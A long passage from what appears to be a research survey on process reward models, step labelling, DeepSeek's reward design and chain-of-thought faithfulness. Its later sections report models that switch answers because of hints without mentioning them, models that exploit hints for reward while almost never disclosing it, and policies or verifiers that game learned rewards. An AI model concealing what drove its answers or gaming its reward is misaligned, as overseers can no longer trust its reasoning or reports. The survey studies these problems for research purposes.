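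**Labels from a proof checker.** Rollouts and TIPS need a final answer to check, which a proof does not have. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Claude models wrote each step of a proof in both mathematical prose and Lean's language, without seeing whether Lean accepted it. Steps before the first failure were labelled "correct", and the failing step and all later ones were labelled "incorrect". Because Lean can reject sound mathematics over syntax details, another model call classified each failure and could try one repair. The final dataset has 10,634 proofs and 152,005 labelled steps.

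The labels for correct proofs seem reliable. In an audit of an early version, Claude Opus 5 disputed one of 52 "correct" labels, but it found no error in 20 of 47 proofs labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed the kinds of failure that came mostly from the formal language. In the two largest categories they kept, Claude still considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on these labels beat the same model trained on PRM800K on four of five benchmarks. One of them was a set of human-graded proofs for International Mathematical Olympiad problems, where it scored 66.4 per cent against 57.0. On ProcessBench, it barely improved:

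| Training method | Source of the training signal | Starting model | Comparison F1 | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-aware relabelling | Corrected rollouts | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.4, with uncorrected rollout labels | 57.4 |
| Unsupervised PRM | Probabilities of plus and minus signs | Qwen2.5-14B | 37, scoring solutions separately | 48 |
| TIPS | Answer checks | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 60.3, before training | 85.2 |
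| LeanPRM | Lean proof checker | Qwen3-4B | 74.3, before training | 74.9 |
| PRM800K, in LeanPRM's comparison | People | Qwen3-4B | 74.3, before training | 83.0 |

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the weak ProcessBench result partly to a difference in standards. Their labels count a missing justification as an error, while ProcessBench does so only if the gap makes the solution invalid. PRM800K's short solutions also resemble those in ProcessBench more than full proofs do.

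The final scores in the table are a poor basis for ranking the sources of labels. Training on PRM800K gave an F1 of 56.5 in the Qwen team's comparison and 83.0 in the later study, mainly because the later researchers used a newer model that reasons before it labels. That model scored 74.3 without any training on step labels, which is higher than the score of the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on filtered data.

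### What human step labels are still used for

Developers no longer need human step labels to train a model that is good at finding errors in mathematics problems with known answers. Such labels can still help, as PRM800K did for Qwen3-4B, and some PRMs combine them with explanations from a stronger model. The 2026 paper *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports that a PRM trained on pseudo-labels had a very low F1 on ProcessBench, and concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors. The TIPS result suggests that their importance depends on the method.

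Human labels are harder to replace in testing. The four newer methods were all tested on ProcessBench, and Xie and colleagues also used PRM800K to check their corrected labels. Without such data, the researchers would have had to rely on final answers, which can be misleading. For example, the Qwen team's rollout labels did better than human ones in best-of-8 tests. When Fan and colleagues applied TIPS to an older Qwen model, its predictions of the outcome kept improving while its step labels got worse. They needed ProcessBench to discover this problem, but the solution they now suggest can be applied without step labels. They would stop training when the outcome predictions level off and the written reasoning gets shorter.

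Without human-marked tests, there would still be good reason to trust these PRMs to choose answers, because an answer key can confirm their choices, but much less reason to trust their verdicts on individual steps. LeanPRM has the best claim to an independent standard, but its audit relied on one Claude model checking the work of others. Its researchers say that most of the evidence that their PRM works on other proofs comes from outside benchmarks.

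A test set needs far fewer labels than a training set. ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions, while OpenAI trained its PRM on 75,000. But the annotators have to be better than the models they are testing, and ProcessBench's experts already needed reference solutions and failed to agree on nearly a third of their cases. An easier approach is to have a model insert known errors into sound solutions and ask people to confirm them, since checking a known error takes less work than finding an unknown one. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes PRMBench, another test of step labels, as built this way. However, inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own.

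## DeepSeek: from rejecting step rewards to grading whole proofs

Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a PRM than ProcessBench, because the policy keeps changing in ways that raise the score the PRM gives it. DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, tried PRMs in reinforcement learning, gave them up and rewarded its reasoning model for correct final answers instead. Ten months later it published a model trained to write proofs, which often have no final answer to check, and it needed mathematical experts to grade them.

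### Rewards that a program could compute

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), first published in January 2025, describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no worked solutions to imitate. Its reward gave equal weight to whether the final answer was right and whether the response kept its reasoning and answer in the required places. DeepSeek put no other limits on the reasoning, because it suspected that human ways of solving problems would restrict what the model could discover.

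R1-Zero generated 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every training step, or about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 steps. Each response could run to 32,768 tokens, and later to 65,536. By comparison, OpenAI trained its PRM on human labels for 75,000 much shorter solutions. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature* that September, concluded that reasoning abilities depend on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, not on large-scale human annotation.

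People still had work to do on the second model, R1. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so annotators rewrote some of it in a natural, conversational style. A language model followed their examples to rewrite more, and people checked its output. After training on thousands of such examples, R1 went through reinforcement learning, further imitation of selected responses, and a final stage of reinforcement learning that added general requests:

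| Kind of prompt | Number | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | A program compares the final answer with a reference |
| Programming | 17,000 competition problems and 8,000 bug fixes | Tests run on the code |
| Science | 22,000 | A program checks the option chosen |
| Logic | 15,000 | Automatic checks |
| Helpfulness | 66,000 | A reward model trained on another model's preferences |
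| Harmlessness | 12,000 | A reward model trained on responses marked safe or unsafe |

DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, supplied the helpfulness labels by judging each pair of responses four times, with the two responses in random order. The researchers averaged the four judgements, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and kept chosen and rejected responses similar in length overall. The resulting reward model read only R1's final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning. The safety model also read the reasoning, and scored responses individually instead of learning from pairs.

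DeepSeek used these learned rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. When it trained against the helpfulness model for longer, the reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, got worse. As intended, the final stage raised R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers to everyday requests, from 62.1 to 87.6, and barely changed its AIME accuracy, which went from 78.1 to 79.8 per cent.

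### Why DeepSeek gave up process reward models

The case against PRMs is one paragraph in an appendix on failed attempts. It refers to DeepSeek's experiments but gives no figures from them, so readers have to judge each objection on other evidence.

One objection is that general reasoning has no obvious steps. OpenAI had trained its model to put each step on a separate line, which suits a short algebra solution. R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on 2024 mathematics competitions, and much of that kind of reasoning is checks, false starts and second thoughts. *DeepSeek-R1* does not test how well people or models can divide this text into steps. It does explain, as a reason for choosing group relative policy optimisation, that a long response may later revise or contradict its beginning, so part of the response is a poor guide to the final reward. Step labels have the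 same problem. If the model makes an algebraic slip and corrects it three paragraphs later, marking the slip as wrong penalises a response that worked, but marking it as right teaches the PRM that the algebra was sound.

DeepSeek also argued that it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because labels from models may be unsatisfactory and human labeling cannot keep up with training. Xie and colleagues found many errors in rollout labels, which mostly supports this argument for early 2025. The objection has since weakened for short mathematical solutions, where TIPS found errors well without step labels. Nobody has shown comparable accuracy on reasoning as long and untidy as R1's.

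The remaining objection is that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the policy finds ways to score well without reasoning well. The paper cites Gao and colleagues for this, who measured over-optimisation with reward models for whole responses. DeepSeek's own example, the falling Codeforces results, came from the helpfulness model. Neither is a test of a PRM, but a policy could exploit one by padding its solutions. If the reward is the sum of the step scores and the PRM gives every sound step 0.95, a ten-step solution earns 9.5, and the same solution with twenty true but pointless remarks added earns 28.5.

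This last objection applies to any learned reward, and DeepSeek also rejected outcome reward models for reasoning. It was therefore choosing between programs and learned models as graders, more than between grading answers and grading steps. The researchers accepted that PRMs were good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but found the benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation, which includes retraining the PRM as the policy changes. They also warned that their failure did not prove the method unworkable.

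### Which step deserves the blame

A reward for the final answer leaves open which parts of a long solution caused the result. Researchers call this the problem of credit assignment. Group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek used, handles it very crudely. It turns the reward r of each response into an advantage:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

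The formula that Yang and colleagues give assigns the same advantage to every token of a response. If 4 of 16 responses to a problem are right, and the formatting reward is left out, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If a wrong response has ten steps and the mistake is in the eighth, the update penalizes the seven correct steps before it as much as the mistake.

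Over many responses these errors tend to average out. Suppose half the responses begin with step A, which leads to a right answer 40 per cent of the time, and half with step B, which does so 10 per cent of the time. The average advantage is then +0.35 for A and −0.35 for B, so training favours A. But individual values vary so much that the average for A lies two standard errors above zero only after about 43 responses containing it, whereas one reliable judgement of the step would be enough.

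Hard problems are worse. If a model solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts, all 16 responses will be wrong 72 per cent of the time. Every reward then equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the group, even if one response failed at its last step and another at its first. A step reward could score those two responses differently.

It could also avoid the padding problem by rewarding progress, meaning the change a step makes in the chance of reaching the right answer. Suppose this chance is 0.25 at the start, 0.50 after the first step, 0.50 after the second and 0.10 after the third, and the fourth step gives a wrong answer. The rewards for the four steps are +0.25, 0, −0.40 and −0.10. The third step gets the largest penalty, and a true remark that doesn't change the chance gets no reward. If the chances are exact, the rewards always add up to the final result minus the starting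 chance, here −0.25, so the policy gains nothing by favouring good-looking steps over a correct answer.

The chances are only estimates, and computing them takes a lot of compute. With 16 responses of ten steps each, sampling eight continuations from every step, as for Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, adds 1,280 continuations per problem. A learned model can predict the chances with much less compute, but a policy in training can exploit its errors.

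### When final answers contain enough information

Final answers can, in principle, show which steps are good without anyone labelling the steps. Suppose a solution has two steps, the model writes either a sound or a faulty version of each, and the answer is right only if both are sound. Only one of the four combinations gives the right answer, and comparing it with the others identifies the faulty version of each step.

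The argument holds only if the answer check is accurate and a bad step changes the answer, which it did not in the face-mask problem. The model must also try the alternatives often enough and in different combinations, because comparing responses cannot reveal a mistake they all contain. The exact wording of a step seldom recurs in real solutions, so the learner must also recognise when differently worded steps are alike.

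DeepMind's outcome reward model seems to have managed this in school mathematics. DeepSeek could do without step labels because a program can grade millions of mathematical responses. Step labels could be more useful for a model that takes hundreds of actions in an office system or a laboratory, where each attempt is slow. Yang and colleagues describe credit assignment over long sequences as central to such tasks.

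### Experts who grade whole proofs

DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training because their correctness is hard to determine. When a problem asks for both a number and a proof, a correct number does not make the proof valid. According to *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

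Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems, mainly from olympiads and team selection tests. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematical experts scored a random sample:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Complete and rigorous, with every step justified |
| 0.5 | Sound overall, but with minor errors or missing details |
| 0 | A fatal error or a critical gap |

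A proof that relied on a published result had to prove that result too. The same scale applied to every problem, unlike HealthBench's criteria, which physicians wrote for particular conversations.

The paper gives the number of problems (17,503) but not the number of proofs that experts graded, the number of experts, or how often they agreed with each other. Agreement matters here because even ProcessBench's experts often disagreed about where a solution first went wrong.

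The researchers used the grades to train a verifier, a language model that reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives it a score. Provided that it kept to the required format, its reward was

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

If an expert gave a proof 0.5 and the verifier gave it 1, the verifier earned 0.5.

### Checking the verifier's criticisms

This reward had the weakness that the verifier was supposed to fix, because it could reward a correct answer reached for the wrong reasons, as in the face-mask solution. If a proof had a fatal gap, the verifier could miss the gap, invent some other error, give the proof a score of 0 and earn the full reward.

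The researchers therefore asked experts to grade the verifier's criticisms too, also with 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a second model on these grades. This "meta-verifier" judges whether the flaws the verifier reports exist and whether they justify its score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's old reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct score with entirely invented reasons now received no reward.

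The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. However, the meta-verifier that measured this quality had also supplied the reward, so some of the improvement could be over-optimisation. Fresh grades from experts would have been better evidence.

Next, the researchers used the verifier as the reward model for a policy that writes proofs. At first, when they asked the policy to assess its own proof, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found a flaw. They changed the reward to

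reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score depends on how close the policy's own score is to the verifier's and on the quality of its self-criticism. If the verifier gives a proof 0, the policy receives no reward if it rates the proof as perfect and 0.24 if it describes the flaw accurately. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 1. The policy can therefore raise its reward by finding and fixing its mistakes before it answers.

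### When automatic labels replaced the experts

As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and the experts took longer to find them. DeepSeek first helped them by generating several of the verifier's criticisms for each proof, so that they could check suspected flaws instead of searching for them. The researchers then automated the checking too:

- The verifier analyses each proof many times.
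- The meta-verifier assesses each reported flaw several times, and a majority decides whether it is real.
- If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this check, the proof receives that score.
- If no reported flaw survives, the proof receives a 1.
- The researchers discard any other proof or send it to an expert.

An invented example shows why both models are needed. If the verifier notices a flaw in only 10 per cent of its attempts, it will find that flaw at least once in 64 attempts 99.9 per cent of the time. But if it also invents a flaw in 5 per cent of its analyses of sound proofs, 96 per cent of sound proofs will receive at least one false report of a flaw. Repetition helps only if the meta-verifier can reject most of these false reports. It does not help with errors that the verifier never notices, and a proof with only such errors would enter the training data with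 a score of 1.

In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure replaced the experts entirely. Shao and colleagues state that quality checks showed good agreement with expert judgements, but they give neither a figure for this agreement nor the total number of rounds. The experts' earlier grades still shaped every automatic label, since both models had learned from them.

### Results in competitions

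For the hardest problems, the model began with 64 proofs and analysed each of them 64 times, which makes 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. Experts marked the proofs that scored highest:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
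| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit for another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The first two results were at gold-medal level. In the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, the model scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and it usually identified the real flaws in its other proofs. Experts gave the final marks, so this agreement is the best evidence that the verifier had learned their standard, though it covers only 24 problems. The model also wrote better proofs than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 of DeepSeek's own problems, but that comparison is much weaker evidence because the judge was the verifier used to train DeepSeek's model.

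Seed-Prover, a system that writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems. A program such as Lean can check formal proofs without experts or a learned verifier.

DeepSeek's verifier examines individual steps, but the policy receives one score for the whole proof and one for its self-assessment, so nobody has to decide where a step begins and ends. The scores still reward or penalize all tokens together, as in R1's training. To keep the verifier reliable, DeepSeek retrained it on newer proofs. In January, it had cited the resources needed for this kind of retraining as a drawback of PRMs.

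### Step rewards in 2026

Published work from 2026 suggests that rewards for results are still the norm where a program can check the answer. Yang and colleagues say that training in mathematics and code commonly uses a single reward after the answer. Bhat (2026), in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also treats this as standard, but objects that it doesn't show where a failed attempt went wrong. He considers learned PRMs too easy to exploit and proposes using programs to check every intermediate result instead. Bhat works for CoreThink AI and is promoting his own method, which applies only to tasks whose intermediate results can be checked.

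The methods common in published research are weak evidence of how the strongest commercial models are trained, because developers don't have to disclose how they compute rewards. OpenAI did not disclose this even in its account of the GPT-4o update. A developer could be using step rewards, expert grades of whole solutions, or both without outsiders knowing.

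## Whether a written chain of thought shows the process

A reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before its answer. A label on one step of that text could indicate either whether the step is correct or whether it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the answer. The safety argument for process feedback depends on both, because approving a written step encourages a good method only if the model used that method.

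An annotator sees only the text, and so can judge whether a step is correct but not whether it is faithful. Suppose a multiple-choice question accidentally includes the answer key. The model takes its answer from the key, then writes a sound derivation that ends at the same option. An annotator should label every step positive, as in OpenAI's PRM800K dataset, even though none mentions the key. A wrong step can also be faithful, if the model actually made that error and based its answer on it. To tell such cases apart, a researcher has to change something outside the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes.

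### Hints that change the answer

Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that suggested answers and other biasing features in a prompt changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces tests for such unmentioned influences to this study. The best-known of these tests is in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025).

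The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to the hinted option, they treat the hint as the cause and check whether the chain of thought mentions it:

faithfulness rate = switches to the hinted option that mention the hint / all switches to the hinted option

If a hint changes the answer to 20 questions out of 100 and the model mentions the hint in 5 of those 20, the rate is 25 per cent. The other 80 questions do not count, because the hint had no visible effect on them.

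Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint with questions from two public tests, MMLU and GPQA. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models had not simply run out of space.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning modestly raised the rates at which models mentioned using hints, but the improvement then levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. An outcome-based reward is the same whether a model mentions using a hint or writes a derivation to fit it.

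### Twelve open models

Young repeated the test on 498 questions with 12 models with public weights. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought relied on the hint. By its judgements, faithfulness ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Faithfulness depended little on model size, since two models with 32 billion parameters differed by almost 25 percentage points.

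Young also applied a second method, which accepted any chain of thought containing certain keywords and sent the rest to three other language models for a vote. The two methods often disagreed:

| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Faithful, according to Claude | Faithful, according to keywords and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
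| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as an acknowledgement. A model that writes "the professor may be right, but let me check" and then reasons to the professor's answer has mentioned the hint without saying that it affected the answer. The choice of method also changes the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came seventh of the 12 models according to Claude and first according to the other method. Young compared the two methods with each other but didn't check either against human labels, so it's unclear which, if either, is right.

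DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 74.8 per cent, almost twice the 39 per cent that Chen and colleagues had measured. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier experiment, and that Claude, the judge, used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model. Still, in both experiments R1 often failed to mention a hint that had changed its answer.

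Some switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. Young's sixth hint only reordered the options so that the target came first, and the models switched to the target in 186 of 5,976 attempts. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row of the table were also unrelated to the hint, and none of those chains mentioned it, the true faithfulness rate for that row would be about 50 per cent instead of 35.5. The same correction would change the rates for the other hints much less, because those hints changed far more answers.

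### An incomplete account or a false one

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the conclusion drawn from such tests. They argue that a short text cannot list everything that influenced a large network's output, so a missing hint may mean that the account is incomplete rather than false. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, which left out the hint in at least 80 per cent of the cases where it had changed their answer.

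They then tested whether the reasoning had any effect on the answer, using the probability that the model gave to the hinted option. They took this probability for the original question with the model's original reasoning, and changed one part at a time:

direct effect = probability with the hint added and the original reasoning kept − original probability

indirect effect = probability without the hint but with the reasoning written under it − original probability

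Suppose the original probability is 0.10. If adding the hint raises it to 0.40, the direct effect is 0.30. If the researchers instead leave the hint out but insert the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing it, and the probability rises to 0.35, the indirect effect is 0.25. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, although the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The reasoning therefore helped produce the answer and was not just a justification added afterwards.

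Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for the same question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it approached 90 per cent for Google's small Gemma model but stayed below 50 per cent for the two Llama models. Extra samples made little difference with the other two kinds of hint. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise with the professor hint as a sign that many omissions result from selection. But if each sample had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, independently of the others, at least one of 16 would mention it 89 per cent of the time, and someone who read a single sample would still usually miss it.

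The experiment used a language model to judge whether a chain of thought mentioned the hint, and the model did this poorly. It agreed with the researchers' own labels 80 per cent of the time, but only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. Those figures imply a kappa of about 0.2. The researchers repeated part of the analysis on chains that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

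The objection is a good reason not to call every omission a deception, but it is less helpful to an annotator. If the professor's opinion steered the argument and the written account leaves that out, the annotator will look for the cause in the argument and not find it.

### What readers can tell from the text

People also have trouble telling how the steps they can see depend on one another. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, used counterfactual measurements to determine which steps of a model's reasoning influenced later ones, then asked people to identify them. Participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. On the questions where they agreed most, the majority's choice was right only 42 per cent of the time. Agreement between annotators is therefore weak evidence that they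 have understood how a model used its reasoning, because people can share a natural but mistaken reading.

Labels can be unreliable even when annotators don't need to know the model's hidden process. Three recent projects measured annotator agreement on reasoning text, each with a different kind of label.

In *PRO-Step* (2026), Kim, Lee and Kim trained a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia in several steps. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, marked each step good or bad, and Claude Opus 4.7 relabelled a sample of 500 steps under the same rules. For *MR-Align* (2025), two doctoral students labelled 775 steps by their function in the reasoning, choosing one or two of 15 categories for each step. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), annotators labelled the reasoning that models wrote for logic tasks, then revised their labelling scheme and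 tried again.

| What the labels describe | Who or what supplied them | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of answer steps | Two language models | 0.82 |
| Quality of search steps | Two language models | 0.52 |
| Quality of reasoning steps | Two language models | 0.12 |
| Function of each step | Two doctoral students | 0.51, or 0.83 by a looser standard |
| Logic tasks, reasoning models | Annotators | 0.29, then 0.48 |
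| Logic tasks, other models | Annotators | 0.15, then 0.19 |

The 0.12 in the third row is close to chance, but it comes from only 50 steps, and the true value could be anywhere from slightly below 0 to about 0.4. It also measures agreement between two models, not two people. Kim and colleagues checked QwQ-32B against their own labels for 50 search-and-answer sequences, and the labels matched 84 per cent of the time. However, reasoning steps made up only 0.5 per cent of their training data. If the 50 sequences were typical, they contained about one reasoning step in total, so the human check provides almost no evidence about the kind of step on which the two models disagreed.

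The researchers attribute the disagreement to how hard it is to decide whether a thought adds new and useful information. Under their rules, a step was bad, even if true, unless it verifiably contributed to the answer. Annotators may agree more easily on correctness alone. DeepMind's annotators, who had reference solutions, reached a kappa of 0.915 on the first major mistake in school problems.

Unreliable labels on reasoning steps did little harm in this project because there were so few of them. Training with the step labels raised the average share of exactly right answers across five sets of questions from 32.7 to 34.5 per cent. This gain presumably came from the labels on searches and answers, which made up nearly all of the data.

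### Labelling long reasoning

The step labels in PRM800K and ProcessBench are for fairly short solutions. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had people label 1,236 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and a Gemini model for DeltaBench. The chains averaged 4,418 tokens and covered problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning.

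Labelling every step of such a text would have been too much work, so GPT-4 grouped the steps into sections, one for each subtask. A typical chain had 16 sections. Annotators marked whether each section contained an error, helped reach the right answer, introduced a new approach or reconsidered earlier work. When they found an error, they also recorded the step where it began, explained it and wrote a correction. The researchers used automatic checks to select chains that probably contained errors, as OpenAI had done for PRM800K.

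The annotators had master's degrees or doctorates in the relevant subjects. Three people labelled each chain, two others reviewed the labels, and another five made spot checks. He et al. had some annotators label the same items to measure consistency and asked for revisions when it was too low, but published no agreement figure.

Each chain cost about $15 to label. At that price, labelling the 5.3 million responses that DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated in training would have cost about $80 million, which supports DeepSeek's argument that human annotators could not keep up with training.

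DeltaBench also showed that process reward models trained on short solutions did not transfer well to long reasoning. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter process reward model had an F1 of 29.2 on DeltaBench, compared with 73.5 on ProcessBench. The scores are not strictly comparable, because DeltaBench counts every faulty section and ProcessBench only the first faulty step. The DeltaBench score also depends on the threshold below which a section counts as faulty, and a different threshold raised it to 46.5. The best general model in the comparison, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 40.8.

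On average, annotators considered 27 per cent of the reasoning redundant. This describes how the text reads to an expert but, given what Levy and colleagues found, does not establish that the model could have done without those sections. What the model wrote next may have depended on a remark that looks repetitive and not on an elegant step.

Annotators sometimes repair reasoning as well as label it. A writer who trains language models, circe, in *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, describes how a friend did this for Outlier, a platform belonging to Scale AI:

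- The friend wrote a mathematics question with a single final answer.
- The model received that answer and tried to construct a line of reasoning that led to it.
- If the reasoning failed, the friend marked the first wrong line and rewrote it.
- The model tried again from the corrected line, and usually needed up to three or four corrections to reach a sound solution.

This is a secondhand account of one worker's experience, and other projects may work differently. The Outlier task may have been easier to explain than the rewriting that DeepMind abandoned, since the worker chose the question and presumably knew how to solve it.

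When a model has the answer before it writes a solution, and a person then corrects some of the lines, the resulting text can teach a model what a correct derivation looks like. But it cannot show how the model found the answer, because the model did not have to find it. The text also does not record any single process, because it combines the model's lines with the person's.

### Keeping reasoning text out of the reward

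Rewarding the content of a chain of thought can make it less informative, because the model learns to write what the grader approves of. Some developers therefore try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward. DeepSeek excluded it from R1's helpfulness reward but not from its safety reward. R1 had also been trained to imitate reasoning that people had rewritten, so human editing influenced its chain of thought even where no reward model scored it.

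Zaman and Srivastava give a similar warning about the hint test. If developers trained models to mention hints, the models might learn to do so without revealing more of the other influences on their answers. The test would then lose its value as a measurement. Zaman and Srivastava suggest training with more general objectives that encourage models to reveal what really influenced their answers.

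Excluding a chain of thought from the reward does not make it faithful. In the experiment where models learned to exploit hints, they hardly ever mentioned the hints, even though the reward depended only on the answer. Such a reward removes one reason for a model to write what a grader wants to read, but gives it no reason to report everything that affected its answer.

### Solutions written for a reader

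The argument for step labels is stronger when the written reasoning is itself the product. A pupil reading a worked solution needs each line to be true and to follow from the one before, whether or not the model found the answer that way. A mathematician can likewise accept a proof without knowing how its author discovered it. The experts who graded proofs for DeepSeekMath-V2 were judging what the model was supposed to produce. OpenAI's annotators followed the same principle when they rejected correct steps that were hard for a reader to check.

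A developer can leave the chain of thought ungraded and grade only the solution that follows it. The labels then need to be right about the mathematics, but not about the model's inner workings. Labeling still requires skilled annotators, but they can settle by argument any disagreement about whether one line follows from the previous one.

However, the final answer often omits influences that the chain of thought mentions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used keywords to search 10,506 responses in which a hint had changed the model's answer. In 55.4 per cent of them, words from the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer, while the reverse happened in only 0.5 per cent. An annotator who read only the answers would have missed most of the mentions that the search found in the reasoning.

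If a model writes a proof and leaves out part of how it arrived at it, the omission does no harm, because the reader can check every line. But when a model recommends which job applicant to interview, each reason it states may be true, and an annotator may approve all of them, even though the choice depended on something the model never wrote down. Step labels can establish that the reasons are accurate. To find out whether those reasons determined the choice, someone would have to change the applicant's name or another detail and run the model again.
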